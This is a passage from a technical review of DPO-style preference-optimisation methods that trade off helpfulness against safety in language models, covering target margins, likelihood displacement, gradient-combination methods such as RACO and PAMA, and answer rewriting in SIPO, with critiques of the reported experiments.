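The derivation doesn't fully cover SafeDPO, because it applies to the original helpfulness labels and SafeDPO swaps some of them before using the formula. When the original label puts A above C, the penalty weakens the push towards A, but after the swap it strengthens the push towards C. Nguyen and colleagues justify the swap as a stand-in for a very large penalty, but they also keep a moderate penalty in the loss, so combining the two is still partly a practical choice.

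Their own method, BSO, makes the same swaps and changes the shape of the loss. In the logistic loss, the gradient factor can't exceed 1, so a mixed pair gets at most twice the initial update of a pair with equal safety. BSO's preferred loss has no such ceiling. It weights each update in proportion to

$$R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}, \qquad R = \exp\big(K\,(h_l - h_w) - [\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)]\big),$$

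where $\lambda$ here controls how fast the weight grows and has nothing to do with the multiplier on a safety constraint. The best settings on their smaller model were $K = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Taken literally, these give a mixed pair an initial weight about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times that of a pair with equal safety. Unless the implementation rescales or clips the updates, the pairs that teach helpfulness among safe answers would have almost no effect early in training. That is hard to square with the paper's explanation, which credits the method with keeping those pairs stable.

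Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They report that it gave a better combination of helpfulness and safety than SafeDPO, *Safe RLHF* and Wachi and colleagues' method on both models, though the gain was smaller on the larger one. Results also depended heavily on the settings. They were worse at penalties of 40 or more, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed when $\lambda$ reached 0.6. The derivation helps explain SafeDPO's margin, but these results are weak evidence for replacing SafeDPO's loss.

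### When both answers become less likely

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, raise an objection that applies to every method in this section. DPO and its relatives depend only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of C by 1 and that of A by 4. The gap grows by 3 in C's favour and the loss falls, but the model gives C less often than before. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may include answers nobody has judged. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Margins don't prevent it, and a large margin on mixed pairs may encourage it by prolonging the push against unsafe answers.

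The KL penalty in the original objective should limit such drift because it averages over the policy's own answers, including new ones, but a DPO-style loss compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset. The closed-form derivation is correct if the labels cover every answer the policy might give, but no real dataset comes close to covering them all. Cherednichenko and Klypa therefore call the regularisation in these methods a flawed surrogate for the KL penalty.

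Their alternative separates learning the preference from staying near the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The second term grows whenever either answer becomes more or less likely than under the reference model, so it discourages training from making both less likely. The constant $\tau$, set to 1, is added inside the sigmoid and reduces the update for pairs the model already ranks correctly. SafeDPO's $\Delta$ has the opposite effect. Suan has no second reward and uses ordinary preference pairs, so its developers rely on limiting how much training changes the model to preserve helpfulness.

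They trained models from eight families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, on PKU-SafeRLHF and averaged the results. DPO and SafeDPO resisted attacks best but refused more harmless prompts and gave lower-quality answers. Suan came close to DPO on safety without those drawbacks. On Gemma 2, the likelihood of the preferred answers fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan's regularisation kept it closer to the reference model's.

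These results make likelihood displacement a credible concern in safety training, but they don't establish that it causes over-refusal. Suan's loss also differs from DPO's in that it compares the raw probabilities of the two answers, and the probability of a text falls with its length. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 10-token refusal scores −10 and a 200-token harmful answer scores −200. Because the refusal already scores so much higher, the model would barely train on that pair. If the implementation doesn't correct for length, Suan may refuse less partly because it learns little from short refusals.

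The comparison also favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings through their own experiments but ran the rival methods at their published defaults. Settings and data can change the ranking of these methods considerably. IPO made models only slightly safer in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, but in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment it produced 90% harmless answers, compared with 40% for DPO on the same mixed data.

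## Margins that vary from pair to pair

SafeDPO adds the same target margin to every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, whether the unsafe answer is mildly rude or explains how to hurt somebody. Other methods give each pair its own margin, based on how strongly judges preferred one answer, how confident the model already is, or how one preference compares with another. Most of the evidence for these methods concerns general answer quality, and only a little concerns safety.

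### What a margin does to the gradient

For a pair with reward margin $m$ and target margin $\gamma$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m - \gamma)$, and the factor that scales each update is $\sigma(\gamma - m)$:

| Target margin | Factor at $m=-1$ | Factor at $m=0$ | Factor at $m=1$ | Factor at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
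| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A fixed margin keeps every pair contributing for longer, but two pairs with equal reward margins still get equal factors. With varying margins, a serious pair can have a target of 3 while a near-tie has a target of 0. The serious pair's factor is then almost twice the near-tie's at the start of training, and about ten times as large once both pairs reach a reward margin of 3.

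Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight instead scales its update by the same factor at every stage. A weight of 2 doubles the update, but at a reward margin of 3 the update is already so small that the pair still contributes very little.

### How strongly judges preferred one answer

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, introduced a version of DPO called ODPO, which computes the target margin from a score $s$ for each answer:

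$$\gamma = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with $\alpha = 0$ giving plain DPO. The scores can come from a classifier or from human ratings. The main experiments used the logarithm for $f$ and set $\alpha$ to 1.

With the logarithm, a score gap of $g$ gives a starting factor of $\sigma(\log g) = g/(1+g)$, which is below 0.5 for any gap under 1. Take the request for the acquaintance's address, where the partial answer C is 3 points safer than the full instructions A, and suppose a judge finds the bare refusal B 0.2 points safer than C. The pair "C over A" starts with a factor of 0.75 and "B over C" with 0.17, while plain DPO starts both at 0.5. Training would push hard against the dangerous answer and only weakly towards the refusal, as a developer worried about over-refusal would want.

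In the first ODPO experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Pairs of reviews with the same predicted sentiment had score gaps below 0.5, so their starting factors were below a third. Pairs with opposite sentiments had starting factors between 0.50 and 0.67. The method therefore mostly discounted near-ties and barely strengthened clear preferences. When the researchers used raw score gaps instead of logarithms, the model needed a KL divergence from the reference model of about 1 instead of 0.4 to reach the same reward.

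The toxicity experiment in the ODPO paper is the closest test here of a margin set by the severity of harm. The researchers sampled two answers from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo for each of 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, then scored the answers with a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 training pairs, plain DPO left toxicity close to where it started, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the methods were much closer. It is odd that DPO failed with 9,000 pairs and worked with 10,000, so some of the difference may be noise between runs. The experiment also measured drift from the reference model rather than helpfulness, and a toxicity classifier would miss politely worded instructions for finding someone's home.

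On summaries, where the scores came from human ratings, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

A margin taken from the same objective as the labels can also count that objective twice. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of $g$, and the target margin is $\alpha g$, with its sign reversed when a label contradicts the scores. The loss is then lowest at a reward margin of $(1+\alpha)g$. Plain DPO would reach the same policy with beta divided by $1+\alpha$. Amini and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing the methods across many values of beta in the sentiment and toxicity experiments.

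### The model's own confidence

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, use no extra scores. Their method, γ-PO, raises the target for pairs that the model already separates well and lowers it for pairs with small or negative reward margins, which it treats as possible labelling errors. It chooses the targets for a group of $n$ pairs by minimising

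$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(m_i - \gamma_i) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \gamma_i = n\, p_i\, \gamma_0,$$

where the $p_i$ add up to 1, $p_0$ is the uniform distribution and $\gamma_0$ is the average target. A higher target for one pair must come from lower targets for others. At each training step the program combines the current pairs with a queue of recent reward margins, starts from equal targets, and runs 20 small updates before training the policy with the result.

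The constant $\tau$ limits how far targets can differ. At the minimum, the largest target can exceed the smallest by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma_0/\tau}$. The settings for Llama 3 list $\gamma_0 = 0.4$ and $\tau = 10$, which would allow a difference of only 4%. If the listed $\gamma_0$ is in units of beta, which was 10, the limit is about 49%. Anyone copying these settings can print the targets to check whether they vary.

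Sun and colleagues mainly added their method, γ-PO, to SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO. SimPO has no reference model, defines an answer's reward as beta times its average log-probability per token, and uses a fixed target margin. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, varying the margin from pair to pair raised the average score on two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, by 2 to 6 points over SimPO. With the ordinary DPO loss, an existing method that adjusts beta did slightly better than γ-PO on Llama 3.

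They also flipped some of the training labels at random, using Mistral-7B:

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with varying margins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.9 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |

Varying the margins gave better scores than SimPO at every noise level, but the scores fell just as steeply as noise increased. This is evidence that the method is better overall, but only weak evidence that it handles noise better.

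Neither benchmark tests safety, and γ-PO could weaken safety training. If a model starts out favouring dangerous answers, the pairs that correct this have negative reward margins under SimPO, and γ-PO lowers their targets as though their labels were unreliable. DPO's implicit rewards all start at zero, so the problem would appear only later, for pairs the model is slow to learn.

### Comparing one preference with another

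People find it hard to put a number on how much better one answer is than another. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask an easier question, which is which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. The pairs can have different prompts. For example, a judge might say that C beats A on the address request more clearly than one bread recipe beats another.

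Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the reward margin of the weaker pair as the target for the stronger one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PoP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(m_\theta(\text{stronger}) - \mathrm{clip}_{[0,\,10]}\big(m_{\hat\theta}(\text{weaker})\big)\Big).$$

No gradient flows through the target, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Clipping keeps the target between 0 and 10. The parameters $\hat\theta$ are a slowly moving average of the model's parameters, which keeps the target from changing abruptly between steps.

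Only the stronger preference in each comparison produces an update, so the choice of comparisons affects what the model learns. If comparisons are chosen at random, a preference stronger than 90% of the others produces an update about 90% of the time, and one stronger than 10% does so about 10% of the time. The alternative is to match every preference with weaker ones, so that all preferences produce the same number of updates.

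Chittepu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback. They first derived the comparisons from the dataset's scores, then repeated the experiment on 5,000 preference pairs with comparisons from GPT-4.1-mini. The win rates over plain DPO come from a reward model. The safety figures come from RewardBench, which tests whether the trained model picks the better of two existing answers.

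| Target margin | Win rate, score-derived comparisons | Safety pairs correct | Win rate, GPT-4.1-mini comparisons | Safety pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.5% | – | 64.1% |
| Fixed at 1 | 54.9% | 71.2% | 53.1% | 63.7% |
| Difference in scores | 61.3% | 75.7% | 56.9% | 63.7% |
| DPO-PoP, random comparisons | 62.4% | 81.9% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| DPO-PoP, equal updates | 57.8% | 81.3% | – | – |

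DPO-PoP with random comparisons had the highest win rate in both experiments. Its lead over score-based margins was small in the first experiment and clearer in the second, where the comparisons came from a source that a developer could use. The large gain on safety pairs disappeared in the second experiment, which also used far less data. The model wrote no answers in the safety test, so neither result shows that DPO-PoP makes a model safer to use.

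The same experiments compared two uses of the scores, as margins and as weights on the loss. After one pass through the data, margins beat plain DPO in 61.3% of comparisons and weights did in 53.7%. After two passes, the figures were 56.1% for margins and 59.5% for weights. The better choice may depend on how long training lasts.

### When the margin is wrong

Suppose a hurried annotator swaps the labels on A and C and also marks the preference as strong. With a target of 3, the pair starts with a factor of 0.95 in the wrong direction, compared with 0.50 under plain DPO. After the model has learned the error to a reward margin of 3, the factor is still 0.50, compared with 0.05 under plain DPO. A varying margin makes mistakes on serious pairs much more harmful, so their labels are worth checking twice.

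Margins based on the model's own confidence reduce the damage from a wrong label when the model ranks the pair correctly, but increase it when the model makes the same mistake as the label.

Comparisons between preferences seem fairly robust to ordinary judging errors. Win rates fell when Chittepu and colleagues flipped comparisons at random, but held steady or rose slightly when they made flips more likely for preferences of similar strength, where a real judge would hesitate.

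Held-out accuracy can improve even when a model's answers get worse. DPO-PoP with equal updates ranked 80% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71% for random comparisons, but its answers won less often. It had learned the weak preferences at the expense of the strong ones. Reporting accuracy separately for near-ties, moderate differences and serious ones would reveal this. A model that improves on mild rudeness but gets worse on dangerous instructions has become less safe, even if its average accuracy rises.

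### Several objectives at once

When training for both helpfulness and safety, a developer could base the margins on the severity of harm. PKU-SafeRLHF grades harmful answers on three levels, so the margin could be 1, 2 or 3 when a safe answer beats a mildly, moderately or severely harmful one, and 0 when both answers are safe. The preference between two safe answers would then depend on helpfulness, without an extra push towards refusals. SafeDPO is similar but simpler, with one margin for all levels of harm, and MODPO takes its margin from a second reward. The toxicity experiment gives some support for graded margins, but it didn't test the balance between safety and helpfulness.

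Comparing preferences with each other could also put safety and helpfulness on one scale. A judge would decide whether a given safety preference matters more than a given helpfulness preference, and the answer would directly set their relative margins. This idea is untested, because the experiments with DPO-PoP used only general preferences.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, handle several objectives by varying weights instead of margins. GPT-4 scores every answer for helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following. The training program then writes a separate version of the prompt for each objective $k$, stating the objective and the score, and adds up the losses:

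$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AMoPO}} = -\sum_{k} w_k \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_k(y_w) - a_k(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $a_k(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$ under the prompt for objective $k$, so the formula has SimPO's reward but no target margin. To set the weights, the program computes the mean and variance of the model's token probabilities for the two answers under each prompt. For each objective, it draws a number from a normal distribution with the corresponding mean and variance. It then exponentiates the numbers and rescales them to add up to 1.

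These weights may be less adaptive than the name suggests. Suppose the mean token probability is close to 0.7 for all three objectives, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Draws of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 would then be unsurprising, and would give weights of 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. Most of the variation would come from chance, because the same two answers probably have similar token probabilities under all three prompts. The weights also favour objectives on which the model is already confident, and that confidence isn't a good reason to give safety more or less influence.

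As written, the loss uses the same winner for every objective, so it can't represent a pair where the more helpful answer is the less safe one. Liu and colleagues report a 28.5% improvement over rival methods, mainly on instruction-following benchmarks. None of their three objectives is safety, so the result has little bearing on conflicts like the one over the acquaintance's address.

### The margin hidden in plain DPO

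Even plain DPO has a margin that varies from pair to pair, if one looks at raw probabilities. Write $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ for how strongly a model favours the better answer. The DPO loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \beta\,\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big),$$

so the reference model sets a target of $\beta\,\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that this target is negative whenever the reference model favours the worse answer. The loss can then fall while the trained model still favours that answer.

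Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.01. The safety gap is 3 and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of C against A by $e^3$, or about 20, which leaves A still 4.5 times as likely as C. In general, the optimal policy favours the better answer only if

$$\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and reinforcement learning pursue the same objective only when this condition holds for every pair seems too strong. In the example, reinforcement learning with the same reward and beta would also leave A 4.5 times as likely as C, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning can favour the worse answer. The condition is better read as a warning about the reference model and beta. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same reward gap would make C overwhelmingly more likely than A.

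They also argue that shrinking gradients can trap training before the order reverses, though this too depends on $\beta$. By the time A and C are equally likely, the factor that scales the gradient has fallen from 0.50 to 0.01 at $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.39 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The proposed remedy is a constraint that keeps the effective margin from going negative, so that the optimal policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. This makes sense for pairs like A and C, but it is harder to justify when judges prefer C to the one-line refusal B. C is long and could be worded in thousands of ways, so any single wording will be far less probable than a stock refusal, even in a model that nearly always offers partial help. A negative target is therefore acceptable for such a pair, and forcing it above zero could distort the model. Comparing average log-probabilities per token would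 reduce the problem.

### Beta and the scale of the margin

Changing beta changes how far training must shift the model to reach a target margin, even if the target stays fixed. To reach a target of 1, training must multiply the odds of the better answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the same target requires a far larger change when beta is small.

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia with SimPO. On pairs with small reward gaps, cutting the margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with large gaps, the same change lowered it only slightly, from 31.5% to 30.2%. They attribute the difference to the data, but they also used a beta of 2 for the small gaps and 10 for the large ones. In log-probability per token, a margin of 6 is therefore a target of 3 for the small-gap pairs and 0.6 for the large-gap pairs, which could explain much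 of why the win rate was so low on the small-gap pairs.

Beta also determines which pairs still affect training. If the better answer already leads by 0.5 in average log-probability, the pair's gradient, including the factor of beta, is 0.38 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.07 at $\beta = 10$. If it trails by the same amount, doubling beta roughly doubles the gradient.

Fan and colleagues remove beta by using a ratio. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers, their loss is

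$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \Big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\xi - \rho\big)\Big]^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1. For example, averages of −1.0 and −1.5 give a ratio of 0.2, and multiplying both averages by any beta doesn't change it. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so it pulls pairs already beyond the target $\xi$ back only weakly.

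The developer sets the target by computing $\rho$ for the training pairs under the starting model and taking a high percentile. Fan and colleagues suggest the 90th to 95th for datasets with small gaps and the 97th to 99.9th for datasets with large ones. This is a sensible way to make targets comparable between datasets. The average reward margins that Bhandari and colleagues measured on two safety datasets differed about fifteenfold, so a fixed target could be easy to meet for most pairs in one dataset and unreachable for most in the other. But a percentile measures how unusual a gap is for the model, not how much harm is at stake, so the developer still has to decide how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness.

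The ratio loss may also help with likelihood displacement, where both answers become less likely. In Fan and colleagues' training curves for AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO with a changing margin, the rewards of both answers fell while the gap between them stayed positive. Under their ratio loss, the better answer's reward rose and the worse one's fell.

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the target margin at zero and adjusts beta during training. After each step, beta falls if the average reward margin is above a chosen level and rises if it is below, which keeps the sigmoid factor from shrinking too early. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on the safety and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF. On both parts, their method had a higher win rate than plain DPO and two other ways of adjusting beta. Each part had separate training runs, so the results don't show that one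 model can do well on both. A falling beta weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a developer should measure how far the final model has drifted from it.

### What to test

A fair test of varying margins compares them with plain DPO at several values of beta and with a fixed margin equal to their average. Without the matched average, a gain may come from a larger average margin. Another useful control assigns the varying margins to pairs at random. If the model does just as well, the margins carry no useful information about the pairs.

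For severity margins, the developer should compare raw differences with logarithms, try at least two strengths, and cap the largest targets. Flipping 10% of the labels on a subset of the data shows how much label errors affect a given setting. A developer with little data could try comparisons between preferences, but the reported gains need careful interpretation because the methods used different numbers of training examples. With 7,500 preference pairs, Chittepu and colleagues reached a 77% win rate using four comparisons per preference, while margins from scores reached 60% with a quarter as many training examples.

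During training, the developer should plot the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers separately. If both fall, the developer should first try a smaller margin or stop training earlier. Final tests should use answers the model writes itself, including answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, because a margin that suppresses severe harm can still make the model refuse too much.

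## Reducing the conflict in the gradients and in the data

The plainest way to train on both objectives uses no margin at all. The developer pools the helpfulness pairs with the safety pairs and runs DPO on the mixture. If a share $w$ of the mixture consists of safety pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pool}} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_H + w\,\mathcal{L}_S,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_H$ and $\mathcal{L}_S$ are the DPO losses on the two kinds of pair. Pooling is cheap, and it is the natural baseline for anything more elaborate. It works badly when the two losses pull the model in opposite directions. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing how the two gradients combine, and by changing the data so that the gradients conflict less.

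### What pooling does

In the request for the acquaintance's address, suppose every helpfulness label prefers the full instructions, A, and every safety label prefers the safe partial answer, C. As with a reward model trained on mixed labels, only the shares of the two kinds of label matter. If $w$ is the share of safety labels, training settles at a reward margin of $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$ in favour of C, however dangerous A is. At $\beta = 0.1$, a safety share of 45% makes C 7.4 times less likely relative to A than under the reference model, while 55% makes it 7.4 times more likely and 60% makes it 58 times more likely. A developer who adds a few thousand pairs to one dataset could therefore reverse the model's behaviour on such requests without meaning to.

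Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, measured how much conflicting labels hurt training. They drew equal-sized subsets from BeaverTails in which the more helpful response was not the safer one in 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs. They trained Alpaca-7B on each subset with MODPO and with DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters. With both methods, the Pareto front got worse as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, the front from DPO soups was close to the untrained model's scores. In the full dataset, 53.8% of the pairs conflict.

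The two models in DPO soups never share a training step, so conflicting gradients can't explain that result. More likely, models trained on nearly opposite labels change in nearly opposite ways, and averaging the models cancels most of the changes. A subset with no conflicts also gives the model many examples of the behaviour the developer wants, because every preferred answer is both safer and more helpful than the rejected one. However, removing conflicts narrowed the fronts, leaving less room to choose between a more helpful model and a safer one.

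Pooling safety and helpfulness data can fail even when no pair has opposed labels. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a version of Llama 3 with DPO on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. Safety training alone raised the share of harmless answers from 46.7% to 90.4%. Training on the pooled data raised it to only 56.2%, although the model kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

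### Combining the gradients differently

RACO, a method from Chen and colleagues, computes separate gradients for helpfulness, $g_H$, and safety, $g_S$. It then searches near their weighted sum for an update that does more for whichever objective would otherwise fare worse. It builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an earlier technique for training one network on several tasks.

Each training step starts with the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_H g_H + w_S g_S$, which is what a weighted sum of DPO losses would use. The program then finds correction weights $p_H$ and $p_S$, which add up to 1, by minimising

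$$G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|, \qquad G_p = p_H g_H + p_S g_S.$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction relative to $g_0$. RACO next clips each correction weight so that it can't exceed the developer's own weight for that objective, and updates the model along

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \min(p_H, w_H)\,g_H + \min(p_S, w_S)\,g_S.$$

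A model with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (4, 1) and safety in the direction (−1, 1), and the developer weights the two objectives equally. The gains below are rates of improvement at the start of the step.

| Update | Direction | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (1.5, 1.0) | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| RACO with $c = 0.4$ | (1.0, 1.5) | 5.5 | 0.5 |
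| Smallest combination of the two gradients | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The weighted sum makes the model less safe, even though another direction would improve both helpfulness and safety. RACO finds such a direction, but it improves helpfulness less than the weighted sum does. The last row shows the rule behind PAMA, which is discussed below.

RACO can't do the same for a single pair with opposed labels, because the pair's two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the correction can only change the length of the weighted update. The method can help only when a batch contains different pairs, some of which allow both objectives to improve.

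Clipping matters when the objectives have unequal weights. In a toy example from Chen and colleagues, one objective has a weight of 5% and the other has 95%. Without clipping, 69% of the correction goes to the minor objective, and the correction points partly against the weighted gradient. Clipping caps that objective's correction weight at 5%, and the correction then points in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient.

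In the same example, one step of the unclipped method improved both objectives, while one step of the clipped method improved the main objective more but made the minor one worse. After 100 steps, the weighted loss was 0.27 without clipping and 0.22 with it, but 0.20 for the plain weighted sum. The paper's theorem that clipping speeds up training compares RACO with unclipped CAGrad, so it gives no reason to expect RACO to be faster than the plain weighted sum.

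The convergence theorem shows that if RACO converges, it reaches a point where the weighted loss is flat. Every such point is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change to the parameters improves both losses, so plain gradient descent on the weighted sum has the same guarantee. The theorem does show that the correction preserves the developer's weighting of the two losses, but whether RACO finds better points is an empirical question. The bound on training time is looser than for the plain method, by a factor of 1.2 at $c = 0.4$ and 2.8 at $c = 0.8$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers full gradients, not the small batches used in practice.

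In tests on BeaverTails, RACO gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than AMoPO or a weighted sum of DPO losses, according to reward models for the two objectives. This held for all four models tested, the 4-billion-parameter base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Each model was trained at five weights on helpfulness, from 0.2 to 0.8. On base Qwen 3 and instruction-tuned Gemma 3, RACO was the only method that consistently avoided improving one objective at the other's expense.

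The win rates are less decisive. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons in each of the eight match-ups. At equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, with three match-ups below 50%. Assuming the sample of 83 prompts inferred earlier, only four of the win rates at the higher weight and two at equal weights are clearly above chance. RACO therefore seems to help most when the weights strongly favour helpfulness, where the plain weighted sum tends to neglect safety.

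One published example also bears on over-refusal. Asked for an explicit sex scene, the instruction-tuned Qwen model trained with a weight of 0.8 on safety refused in one line. The version trained with equal weights also declined, but offered to write a romantic scene instead. One example selected for publication proves little, but it fits the earlier calculation that a high weight on safety can favour a bare refusal over a safe partial answer.

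### Changing the weights during training

In reinforcement learning, the developer can also adjust the reward weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue for this because objectives differ in difficulty, so fixed weights waste effort on those the model has already learned. They add that fixed weights can't reach parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards.

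The second argument is weaker for this problem. As an earlier section showed, with a KL penalty and a policy that can assign any probabilities, each point on the front can be reached with some fixed weight. The front can still curve inward because a real network can't represent every policy, or because training stops early.

Their first method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the combined reward by

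$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}),$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{HV}$ is the amount by which the latest model increased the hypervolume of the front on validation data. The factor is 0.5 when the model made no progress, and it approaches 2 after a large advance. Since it applies to the whole reward, it leaves the balance between objectives as it was and acts more like a variable learning rate. In GRPO, one of the three algorithms in the tests, it may do nothing at all. GRPO normally divides the differences between rewards by their spread, which cancels any common factor.

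Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. When they used a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, with reward weights that favoured accuracy, the method raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and made answers slightly shorter and clearer. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. These differences are small, and the main tests did not measure helpfulness or safety.

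A second method is for developers who state no preferences among the objectives. It uses the gradients to estimate how much each objective contributes to overall improvement, and shifts weight towards those that contribute most. On the same mathematics problems, it gave better Pareto fronts than three sets of fixed weights. However, it could lower the weight on safety because safety is hard to improve, even though nobody has decided that safety matters less. The multiplier in *Safe RLHF* also changes the weight on safety during training, but it does so to meet a stated minimum level of safety.

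PAMA, which He and Maghsudi proposed in 2025, uses another method of combining gradients, adapted for language models. Of all the weighted averages of the gradients, it takes the shortest. If that average isn't zero, moving along it improves every objective. PAMA's weakness is that the developer can't choose where on the front the model ends up. In the two-parameter example, its rule gives equal gains to both objectives whatever the developer's priorities. GAPO (gradient-adaptive policy optimisation) is a related method that rescales each objective's gradient before combining the gradients.

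Lu and colleagues report that PAMA reached only 34% to 38% accuracy on problems where fixed weights reached at least 78%. They had to write their own version because the code wasn't public, so the low accuracy may be due to their reimplementation. They also note that PAMA's developers had tested it on pairs of objectives such as positive sentiment and longer answers, which are much easier to satisfy together than accuracy and brevity.

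### Writing better answers

Changing the update leaves the training pairs as they are. If a pair offers only a helpful but unsafe answer and a safe but unhelpful one, no way of combining gradients can show the model anything better. Li and colleagues therefore have the model write a third answer that beats both originals on both objectives. Their method, SIPO, works as follows:

1. Train one model with DPO on helpfulness and another on safety.
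2. For each conflicting pair, generate new answers by mixing the two models' next-word predictions in several proportions.
3. Have the models criticise each new answer from the point of view of both objectives, and revise it.
4. Keep an answer only if the models' implicit rewards place it above both originals on every objective. If several qualify, keep the one with the highest average.
5. Continue training both models with the new answer preferred to each original.

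The last step includes a term that directly raises the probability of the new answer, which should also limit the likelihood displacement described earlier. None of the steps needs new human labels.

If a user asks how to deal with a noisy neighbour, one answer might recommend threats and another might say only "talk to your landlord". An answer that explains how to keep a record, approach the neighbour and complain to the council can easily be better than both. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs used earlier, 260 of the 420 conflicts were between two safe answers or two unsafe ones, and a better answer probably exists for most of these. No answer is better than both A and C in the address request, because an answer more helpful than A would have to locate the person even more effectively, so it couldn't also be safer than C.

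On BeaverTails, SIPO produced a better front than MODPO, DPO soups and a weighted sum of DPO losses. It also beat MOD, which mixes the predictions of two models and was the best of the other methods. SIPO uses MOD to generate its final answers, so part of its lead over the DPO methods comes from running two models at once. When Li and colleagues applied SIPO to DPO soups, which yields a single model, the front still improved considerably.

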